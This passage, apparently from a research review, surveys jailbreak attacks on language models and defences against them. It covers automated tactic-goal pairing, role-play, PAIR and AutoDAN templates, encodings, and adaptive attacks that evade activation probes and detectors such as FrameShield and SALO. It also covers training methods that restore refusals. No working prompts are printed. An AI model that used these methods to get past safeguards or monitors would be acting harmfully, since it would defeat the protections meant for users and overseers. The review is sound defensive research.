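The network works from embeddings, so what it learns about one goal carries over to similar goals. For example, if a question about one prescription drug gets a harmful answer, the network's estimates for questions about other drugs will tend to rise. The system can't reuse a combination that has succeeded, so the network has to learn something more general than a list of successful combinations.

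Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts against each of three open-weight models. They tested one version of the network that explored widely and another that concentrated on whatever had been working:

| Target | Random pairing | Learned, exploring widely | Learned, concentrating on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

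The last column overstates how many more of the model's weaknesses the network found. Against Llama-3-70B, random pairing had 876 successes covering 864 different goals. The concentrating version had 4,500 successes, about five times as many, but they covered only 1,052 goals. The exploring version had 1,552 successes covering 1,321 goals. A team that wants examples of many different failures would do better with the exploring version, despite its lower success rate.

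Some of what the network learned applied to more than one model. After training against Mistral-7B, the concentrating version succeeded 25% of the time against Llama-3-70B with no further training, compared with 9% for random pairing and 45% when it was trained against Llama-3-70B itself.

The network narrowed its range of goals much more than its range of tactics. Against Mistral-7B, the concentrating version's goals grew increasingly similar, but it still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues suggest that these models are guarded against particular kinds of request, and not necessarily against particular kinds of tactic, which would mean that the goal influenced success more than the tactic did.

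The pattern could have other explanations. A language model wrote the final attacks, and if it applied the tactics loosely, the choice of tactic would make little difference whatever the target's defences. The successful goals against Llama-3-70B also leaned towards medical and health topics, where harmful questions are often hard to tell from ordinary ones. The target might have answered some of those without any tactic, and an automated judge might have marked some acceptable answers as harmful.

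Random pairing did no better with more tactics, with 2,521 successes against Mistral-7B using one tactic per attack and 2,503 using three. By contrast, in *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) expressed attacks as combinations of basic text transformations, defined separately from any request, and found that success generally rose with the number combined. Wei and colleagues' suspicion that combined attacks are the hardest to resist may therefore hold for combinations found by searching, but not for tactics combined at random.

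In a final test, Zymet and colleagues fixed the goal and let the network choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts per goal. It succeeded on every HarmBench goal against Mistral-7B and on 93% against Llama-3-70B. This is good evidence that nearly all of these goals can be achieved within 150 attempts, but weak evidence that the network chose tactics well, because random pairing would also do much better with that many attempts. A fair comparison would give random pairing the same goals and number of attempts.

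### Does success come from the template, the goal or the pairing?

There is good evidence that some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others, and that the choice of template matters. There is much less evidence that particular templates work better for particular goals, mainly because few studies are designed to detect this.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated attack more than once on 100 harmful goals. Each run started a new search for a combination of framing sentences that would work on Vicuna-7B. Success on each goal had a correlation of 0.62 between runs, where 0 would mean the goal made no difference and 1 would mean exactly the same goals succeeded each time. At the attack's 74% success rate, this correlation implies that two runs would have the same outcome on roughly 85 of the 100 goals, compared with about 62 if the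 goal made no difference. The goal therefore matters a lot here, but the outcome still changes on about 15 goals because of chance in the search.

That luck makes it hard to tell whether a template suits a goal. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested three versions of PAIR (role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority) on 100 HarmBench goals. On Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of goals and the three together succeeded on 88%. They conclude that each template works on goals the others miss.

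Three attempts will usually reach more goals than one, however, even if all three use the same template. The last column below estimates how many goals the three versions would reach together if each succeeded at its measured rate on a random selection of goals:

| Model and number of revision rounds | Best version | At least one of the three | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one round | 24% | 48% | 49% |
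| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 75% | 93% | 96% |

If each version had its own specialities, the three together should reach more goals than expected by chance. They reach slightly fewer, as would happen if some goals were harder for all of them. Both effects could be present and offset each other, so this doesn't rule out specialities. The obvious check is to run one version three times and count the goals it reaches, but the experiment ran each setting only once.

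Repeating a request can produce apparent successes without a template. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times each. The stricter of their judges had counted no successes for direct requests to this model in their main test, but after 100 tries it counted at least one success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. When an attack makes dozens of attempts per goal, successes credited to its template may therefore be partly due to repetition.

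Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the same study, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fictional-scene template by 32 percentage points on Vicuna. The researchers then limited both to five replies per goal, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. Under that limit, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

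Comparisons between templates are also unreliable when the templates are tested on different goals. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), people chose their own techniques for nine tasks. Unlike the WildTeaming collection, this one includes failed attempts, so success rates can be calculated. Conversations with no recognisable technique succeeded only 6% of the time. But one task was unusually easy, with a 48% success rate, and it distorted the ranking of techniques. A well-known persona template ranked as the most effective composite strategy only when the researchers excluded that task.

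*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) has a similar problem because the seven published attacks it studies don't share one list of goals. One judge found that the direct requests behind one attack succeeded 11% of the time without the attack, compared with 5% for another. The paper advises comparing each attack with its own direct requests instead of with the other attacks, and its statistical analysis controls for the difficulty of the goal.

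Such a control accounts for differences in goal difficulty, but it doesn't test whether a template works better on some goals than on others. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimated separate effects for the attack strategy and the scenario without an interaction term, so it assumed, without testing, that role-play gives the same boost in every scenario.

Tactics do seem to interact within a template. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) took role-play templates apart and tested a scenario, a closing instruction and a persona in different combinations on four models. Without the persona, the scenario and closing instruction together raised the rate of harmful answers by an estimated 35 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. With the persona, they raised it by an estimated 9 points less than the sum. Both estimates are uncertain. Depending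 on how the replies that the judge was unsure about are counted, the first could be anywhere from minus 10 to plus 64 points. The results still give some reason to doubt that a tactic has the same strength in every template.

The latest version of the MLCommons benchmark has nearly the right design for studying templates and goals together. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests in eleven categories to eight open-weight models, both directly and inside several kinds of attack. The attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11% to 19%. Role-play templates and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format were the most effective. Requests about violent crime and weapons of mass harm showed the largest increases.

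The published results are averages over all goals for each kind of attack, or over all attacks for each category of harm, so outsiders can't tell whether role-play was especially effective for violent crime or equally effective for every category of harm. MLCommons withholds the more detailed results partly because they could help attackers and partly because its automated judge isn't yet accurate enough to make those results reliable.

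The choice of requests also affects which goals look vulnerable. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models answered unsafely when asked directly, then favoured those that most of the models handled safely. This leaves room for an attack to make a difference, but it excludes any request that all twelve models handled safely. The excluded requests may include the ones developers most want to test with templates.

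Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the direct requests. They may have failed to understand some of the disguised prompts, or the judge may have scored their answers wrongly. Maple and colleagues also suggest that these models may have refused because of the template, largely regardless of the goal inside it.

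## Inside the model: are template and goal represented separately?

A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model reacted to the template or to the harmful goal inside it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of activations for every token, and the model uses those from the last layer to choose the next token. If the template and the goal affect the activations in distinguishable ways, a defender could check for either one before the model answers.

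### Framing as a set of weights

Farzam and colleagues begin with a formal model. They write a prompt as

X = S(G, F),

where G is the goal, F is the framing (their word for the template), and S is the process that combines the two into text. The goal determines a task, and performing that task brings benefits and penalties on several considerations, such as helpfulness and harm. The framing determines how much weight each consideration gets. The model scores the prompt by adding up

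weight × (benefit − penalty)

over all the considerations, and complies if the total is above a threshold that it learned in training.

Suppose helping with a burglary has a helpfulness benefit of 4 and a harm penalty of 6, and the threshold is 0. If the framing weights helpfulness at 0.4 and harm at 0.6, the score is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2, so the model refuses. A framing with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2, so the model complies, though the burglary is just as harmful.

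If the formula has only these two considerations, the framing weighted 0.8 to 0.2 works on every goal whose penalty is less than four times its benefit. Every framing has a cut-off of this kind, so when attacks are recombined, a stronger framing works on all the goals that a weaker one does, and more. Different templates can suit different goals only if there are at least three considerations. For example, one framing might then play down illegality and another physical danger.

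Farzam and colleagues adapted the formula from research on human attitudes, and they don't estimate benefits, penalties or weights for any real model. The formula also fits some attacks better than others. In it, the framing changes only the weights, so the model should register the harm in full and comply anyway. That is plausible where training objectives compete, but a cipher might keep the model from registering the harm at all.

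### Training a network to separate them

Farzam and colleagues needed prompts in which either the goal or the framing changes while the other stays fixed, so that they could look for each in activations. They started with harmless requests and jailbreaks produced by PAIR, the prompt-revising attack. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each prompt with a new goal in the same framing and with the same goal in a new framing, up to ten times each way. They also added a plain version of each goal. The resulting dataset, GoalFrameBench, has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 pairs that share a framing.

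They used these pairs to train ReDAct, a small network that attaches to one layer of a language model and leaves the model unchanged. ReDAct has two heads, and each converts the layer's activations into a shorter list of numbers. The goal head is trained to produce similar lists for prompts that share a goal and different lists for prompts that don't. The framing head is trained to do the same for framings. Training also penalises overlap between the two lists and requires a decoder to rebuild the original activations from both lists together, so that the heads don't discard useful information.

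Farzam and colleagues deliberately keep the overlap penalty mild rather than aim for full independence. Not every goal fits every framing, so the framing gives some information about the goal. They argue that the two lists must preserve this relationship for a decoder to rebuild the activations from them. Forcing the overlap towards zero could also remove information about how goal and framing interact, which a detector might need.

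This is a good argument that the two lists will be statistically related, but it doesn't show that they must overlap as ReDAct measures it. ReDAct multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squares the total. The result can be zero even if one list perfectly predicts the other, for example when each list has zeros wherever the other doesn't. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of separation. The paper's mathematical guarantee shows that with unlimited data each head would capture everything about its own factor, but not that it would exclude the other factor.

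The measured separation is partial. Farzam and colleagues report η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a representation that goal labels or framing labels account for. For Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, the figures are:

| | Association with goal | Association with framing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal representation | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Framing representation | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The goal representation is twice as strongly associated with the goal as with the framing, but the framing representation is only slightly more associated with the framing than with the goal. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for Mistral-7B. In one, the framing representation is marginally more associated with the goal (0.26) than with the framing (0.25).

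Some of this apparent mixing may be a statistical artefact, because η² is above zero even for random labels when there are many categories. There are probably about 983 distinct goals, since there are 983 plain prompts. If the analysis covered all 6,269 prompts, random goal labels would give an η² of about 982 ÷ 6,268, or 0.16. Most of the 0.18 association between the framing representation and the goal could then be noise. The same correction would lower the 0.37 and the 0.22, the latter by an amount that depends on the number of distinct framings.

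### Flagging unusual framings

FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, uses only the framing representation. It first records how this representation usually varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench. It then measures how far a new prompt's representation departs from those patterns and flags the prompt if the departure is above the 95th percentile, which should flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

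One version uses the model's last layer. The other uses whichever layer best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones, so it needs some examples of jailbreaks. Farzam and colleagues compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for signs of toxic content and jailbreaking in activations. They also tested FrameShield on categories of goal that it had not been calibrated on. These are the accuracies:

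| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer | Chosen layer, unseen goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
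| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

The chosen-layer version beats JBShield on all eight models, and the last-layer version loses only on Llama-2-7B. Farzam and colleagues expect FrameShield to carry over to new goals because it relies on the framing. But in the test, the chosen-layer version's accuracy fell on five of the eight models, including from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B. Those drops make sense if the framing representation still contains information about the goal. The choice of layer may also be fragile. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that the layers most indicative of safety vary between models, and even between prompts on the same model.

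FrameShield does less well in a second comparison, on the original PAIR jailbreaks. Its last-layer version is more accurate than JBShield on six of the eight models, but JBShield has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on six. On Qwen3-4B, JBShield is better on both measures, with 87% accuracy against 84% and an F1 of 0.88 against 0.68.

The detectors in that second comparison may also have been tested on different mixes of prompts, which would make their ranking unreliable. If every test prompt is a jailbreak, false alarms are impossible, and a detector with accuracy a must have an F1 of 2a ÷ (1 + a). The figures for LlamaGuard and GradSafe fit this formula to within rounding on every model, but FrameShield's don't. On Llama-3-8B, its accuracy of 96% would imply an F1 of 0.98, but the paper reports 0.86. JBShield is also a beatable baseline, since *Revisiting JBShield*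 (2026) found that an attacker who knows how it works can evade it.

### Harmless requests in the same framings

A framing detector may flag harmless requests in unusual framings. A novelist who asks for a realistic scene about avoiding drunk driving might use much the same framing as someone who wants help with a crime. A detector that used only the framing would flag both prompts or neither.

GoalFrameBench includes harmless prompts that Farzam and colleagues made by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful prompts. FrameShield needs some information about the goal to distinguish harmless from harmful prompts that share a framing. If that information comes from leakage between the goal and framing representations, FrameShield's accuracy depends partly on the two being incompletely separated.

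The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, but accuracy and F1 allow a rough estimate. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, the last-layer version flagged about 65% of the harmless prompts on Vicuna-7B, and the chosen-layer version about 10%. Both exceed the 5% that the threshold should allow. These estimates average over plain and framed prompts, so the rate could be higher for harmless requests in attack-like framings.

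Similar detectors have failed this kind of test. Many of them are probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but below 44% on harmful requests from two other datasets. They then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When they rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them correctly.

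The probes had learned how the harmful requests were phrased. They also reacted to individual words, and flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in the XSTest test set, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple word-counting classifier was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, nearly as good as the probes.

The models may still represent harm despite these results. Like a model that learns a refusal shortcut, a probe can score well by learning the style of the harmful examples, even when the activations also contain information about harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined the same question in detectors of prompt injection. Their median AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, was 0.99 in the standard test. It fell to 0.87 when each attack was compared with a matched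 version without the attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data raised the median to 0.98 in the matched comparison. Testing FrameShield on the same framings with harmful and harmless goals would answer the objection much more directly than overall accuracy does.

A probe can also fail in the opposite direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a middle-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacked prompts. Their attacker knew about the probe and searched for framings that brought the probe's score into the normal range for harmless prompts. Another probe, on an early layer, distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

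### What a probe can and can't show

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. For example, jailbreaks are often longer than ordinary requests, so a probe could detect many of them by estimating the prompt's length, even if length had no effect on whether the model refused.

To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested a direction in the activations, computed as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger causal evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention worked both ways.

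*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used the same method to identify separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, two signals that usually occur together. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. According to a summary of the work, harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, there may be no single "harmful goal" signal for a detector to find. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that extending its probes to biological weapons would require suitable training data and separate evaluations.

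A signal that reliably identifies harmful prompts can also be a poor way to control refusals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a harm signal identified every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms, but adding it to the activations couldn't restore refusals without making the model refuse many harmless requests.

Farzam and colleagues read the activations but don't change them. Their results show that a trained network can partly recover goal and framing from a model's activations. Testing whether the model itself treats the two separately would take an intervention, such as replacing one framing's representation with another's and checking whether the model's decision changes while the topic stays the same.

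### Do different jailbreaks have the same effect inside?

If different templates change the same thing inside a model, a defence developed against one might also work against others. The evidence on whether templates share this effect is mixed.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, took activations for a harmful request inside a jailbreak and subtracted the activations for the same request asked directly. They averaged the differences over many requests to get a vector for each type of jailbreak. This subtraction measures what a template adds almost directly, and consistency training on activations tries to shrink this kind of difference. Before averaging, the differences clustered by type of jailbreak, so a template had a recognisable effect across many goals.

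Ball and colleagues then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded on four models and subtracted one type's vector while the model processed another type. Most vectors cut the success rate from 100% to below 5%, and the least effective left it at about 14%. A random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. The effect also carried over to machine-optimised gibberish, and between attacks based on competing objectives and those based on mismatched generalisation. The vectors seem to have something in common, but it could be a general shift away from refusal. Subtracting that shift would restore refusals for many attacks, even if each attack produced it in a different way.

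Work on transfer between models also suggests that jailbreaks exploit something general. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests across 20 open-weight models, with ten replies to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by whether they grouped the same harmless prompts together internally. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, so a jailbreak's strength on one was a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts increased both similarity and transfer, which makes a causal link between the two more credible.

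Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. But their result is about one attack working on several models, which would also happen if two similar models shared 33 separate weaknesses, one for each strategy.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. They then held out each of the ten most successful attacks from training in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks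 exploit different features of prompts.

The probes' failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Some attack methods worked far more often than others. On one model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore predict success quite well by learning to recognise each template and how often it worked, but this wouldn't help with a new template. The activations might still contain a shared signal that the probe didn't use. Kirch and colleagues also raised or lowered compliance by changing activations in the directions their probes indicated, so at least some of the features the probes detected affect behaviour.

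More detailed measurements suggest how attacks can differ inside a model but have the same result. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for successful attacks of three kinds. This is the pattern they describe for Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Request | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
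|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request asked directly | high | high | high |
| Persona template | high | low | high |
| Rewriting with PAIR | low | high | high |
| Request disguised as code | low | low | moderate |

The persona template fits Farzam and colleagues' formula well, since the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. PAIR fits less well. Its prompts keep the harmful goal, but the model's harmfulness signal is low by the end of the prompt. This is awkward for the formula because the harmful prompts in GoalFrameBench started from PAIR jailbreaks. For these attacks, the framing seems to change both the model's estimate of how harmful the task is and the weight given to that harm.

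The model complied with PAIR prompts despite a high refusal signal, so relying on a single measurement can mislead. Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm reappear while the model writes its answer, even when they were missing beforehand. By then the model has usually committed to answering. A monitor that checks activations during the answer could catch attacks that a check of the prompt would miss.

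### A detector trained without jailbreaks

FrameShield looks for unusual framings. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for traces of the model's reaction to the harmful goal. To find where in the model a refusal starts, they first ran two prompts that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake" in a question about how to make one. They then copied activations from the bomb prompt into the cake prompt, one small region at a time, and checked whether the model refused to explain how to make a cake.

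Across 40 such pairs, apart from the harmful word itself, the tokens just after it had the strongest effects, in the middle layers. The effect faded towards the end of the prompt. In a larger comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, copying a small region just after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for copying the last token. Many earlier detectors use only the last token, so they may be measuring a weakened signal.

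This also suggests why some attacks should be detectable. In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after the harmful goal can change how the model responds, but it can't alter the activations already computed for the goal. This reasoning doesn't apply to templates that come before the goal or rewrite it, so only a test can show whether the trace survives those attacks.

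Hu and colleagues trained a detector, SALO, to recognise patterns across neighbouring tokens and layers. The training data consisted of about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts from which they had filtered out jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, then left it fixed. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that SALO and an ordinary linear probe detected:

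| Prompt type | SALO on Qwen2.5-7B | Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | SALO on Mistral-7B | Probe on Mistral-7B | SALO on Llama-3.1-8B | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Gibberish suffix | 88% | 83% | 97% | 71% | 85% | 64% |
| AutoDAN | 99% | 99% | 99% | 32% | 100% | 99% |

AutoDAN evolves fluent, human-written templates, so results on it are the most relevant to whether the trace of a harmful goal survives a change of template. SALO detected at least 99% of AutoDAN attacks without training on any of them. Kirch and colleagues' probes did much worse on held-out attacks, but they were predicting whether an attack would work, while SALO only has to detect that the prompt is harmful. The trace of a harmful goal could persist across many templates even if the reasons attacks succeed vary.

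Another result in the same paper shows why detection rates on attacks aren't enough to establish that a detector recognises harm. Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that averages activations over the whole prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B it flagged every gibberish and AutoDAN attack, but only 32% of direct harmful requests, and it was no better than chance at separating harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest. It was probably reacting to the form of the attacks, such as their length, rather than to harm. SALO can't be relying on form alone, because it also detects nearly all direct requests. But Hu and colleagues didn't test it on harmless requests inside an AutoDAN template, a control also missing for FrameShield. SALO's 10% false-alarm rate comes from XSTest, which consists of plain questions, and may not hold for harmless requests inside a template.

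An attacker who can see the detector may also do better than the table suggests. When Hu and colleagues tested such an attack on 70 requests, SALO's detection rate fell from 99% to 84%. Most of the prompts that escaped detection had lost their harmful meaning, and only one both evaded SALO and produced an answer the researchers counted as harmful. The attack used only 50 optimisation steps, so a longer search might succeed more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that adversarial attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every detection method it tested.

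SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm as it reads the prompt. Hu and colleagues warn that the trace may never form if the model doesn't decode an encoded request. They suggest decoding such inputs first or adding a separate filter.

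## Training experiments: does refusal carry over to new templates?

Unlike detectors such as SALO, training changes the model itself. The experiments in this section test how far that change extends beyond the training prompts, and their results differ widely. In one study, training on direct requests did little against jailbreaks. In another, training on fifteen direct requests was enough to block most of them.

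### The model that resisted role-play

An early sign that refusal might be specific to particular templates came in July 2023, when Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and GPT-4. Four of their attacks were popular role-play templates from a jailbreak-sharing website. The strongest of these worked on 75% of 32 harmful requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude. On another 317 requests, it worked on 86% against GPT-4 and again on none against Claude. The paper's text reports a 0% success rate against Claude for every role-play attack, but its detailed results list 9% for one of the four.

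Other styles worked well on Claude. Three attacks that combined an encoding with constraints on the reply succeeded on 66% to 84% of the 32 requests, and at least one attack worked on each request.

Wei and colleagues infer from Anthropic's publications that the company had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If so, the training seems to have taught Claude to refuse role-play templates rather than the harmful goals inside them, since it refused even a harmless control request in those templates.

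Among the five held-out conditions, the closest match to the successful attacks is a new template with a seen goal, because the 32 requests came from the developers' red-teaming and had informed safety training. But nobody outside Anthropic could check what Claude had seen in training, so a controlled experiment needs a model whose training data the researchers chose.

### Direct requests, wrapped requests or both

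*WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers, in June 2024. Its four parts are direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests that resemble them, and wrapped versions of each. Each wrapped version combines two to seven of the mined tactics.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, meaning that they continued its training on chosen examples. They started from the base model, which had no safety training, and added about 300,000 general instruction examples from which they had removed refusals. Different runs added different parts of WildJailbreak, and the full mix used 50,000 examples of each part. The first three result columns below give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless wrapped requests that the model refused:

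| Safety data added | Direct requests | Wrapped requests, same tactics | Separate human-written templates | Harmless wrapped requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Wrapped, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Direct and wrapped, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
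| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but requests wrapped in jailbreak templates still succeeded 57.5% of the time. The model had seen none of these templates in training, though the goals came from familiar categories of harm.

Refusal also didn't carry over completely from wrapped requests to direct ones. The model trained only on wrapped requests, both harmful and harmless, still answered 20.8% of direct harmful requests, which is odd if one expects those to be easier to refuse.

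The 1.7% attack success rate for the full mix is weak evidence that refusal carries over to new templates. The test prompts were new, but the researchers built them with the same method and pool of tactics as the training prompts, so the test covers seen templates with new goals, or new pairings of seen parts. The separate set of human-written templates, known as DAN, is closer to a test of new templates with new goals, and its attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time. Even that rate may be slightly lower than it would be for entirely new templates, because people had probably pasted some of the same famous templates into the chatbots whose logs supplied the tactics.

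Without harmless examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless wrapped requests. Adding harmless wrapped requests to the harmful ones also made the model safer on unfamiliar templates, cutting the success rate of the human-written templates from 44.3% to 16.0%.

Refusal shortcuts would explain this, because a model that relied on familiar tactics would miss the goal in a new template, and the harmless examples removed that shortcut. The runs with harmless examples may also have had more safety data overall, which could account for some of the gain, but probably not most of it. Adding harmless *direct* requests to harmful direct ones only lowered the figure for human-written templates from 49.3% to 43.7%.

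Another run trained on older public safety data, including the DAN collection itself. Compared with no safety data, it cut attack success on DAN templates from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on WildJailbreak's wrapped requests success fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. This resembles the Claude v1.3 result, except that here we know the training data. However, the older data had other weaknesses, since the same run didn't improve even on direct requests.

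### Learning to treat the wrapped request like the direct one

For each wrapped harmful prompt, WildJailbreak reused the refusal written for its direct version. Consistency training turns this pairing into the whole method, and takes the refusal from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it as follows:

1. They took direct harmful requests from HarmBench and made several jailbreaks from each, using role-play, added text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests that hid the harmful one.
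2. They ran the model on both versions and kept only the pairs where it refused the direct request but answered the wrapped one.
3. They saved the model's refusal of the direct request.
4. They fine-tuned the model to produce that same refusal when it saw the wrapped request.

This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. Nobody has to write the refusals, and if the developer changes its refusal policy, it can regenerate the data from the updated model. The method can't teach a model to refuse something it currently answers when asked directly. The second step matters because training for consistency would otherwise spread any unsafe direct answer to the wrapped versions.

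Irpan and colleagues tested the method on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, inside jailbreaks. To check for over-refusal they used harmless wrapped requests from WildJailbreak:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
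| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 73.1% |

On a second set of harmful prompts, WildguardTest, attack success against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47.2% to 8.4%. The share of XSTest's harmless plain questions that the model answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The two tests of harmless prompts are small (about 100 and 86 prompts), so the exact size of the drops on them is uncertain.

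The drops make sense given the training data, in which every wrapped prompt was harmful and every target was a refusal. The same arrangement caused over-refusal in the WildJailbreak experiment. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare methods in isolation, and they expect that adding such examples would fix the problem. They also note that some training settings gave Gemini smaller safety gains but less over-refusal.

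The study's published results don't isolate refusal on new templates, because they pool jailbreaks used in training with unseen ones. The ClearHarm requests were new in both cases. A model that blocked every familiar template and half of the unfamiliar ones could have the same average as one that did equally well on both.

Irpan and colleagues also tried to make the model consistent on the inside. This version compares activations for the text that ends both prompts, and training minimises

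average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(direct)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the original model, and the average runs over layers and shared tokens. The idea is that a model which processes the two prompts alike should answer them alike.

It worked less well, only reducing attack success on ClearHarm to 52.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless wrapped requests. In a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the researchers tracked how each version affected the activations inside Gemma 3 4B. Training on answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though the model's answers became more consistent. So a model can learn to give the same answer to both prompts without representing them as the same request.

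### Scoring the model's own attempts

Ordinary consistency training teaches the model to reproduce a refusal saved in advance. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (May 2026) argues that this makes the model memorise surface features of its training examples. On-policy training instead uses responses written by the current version of the model.

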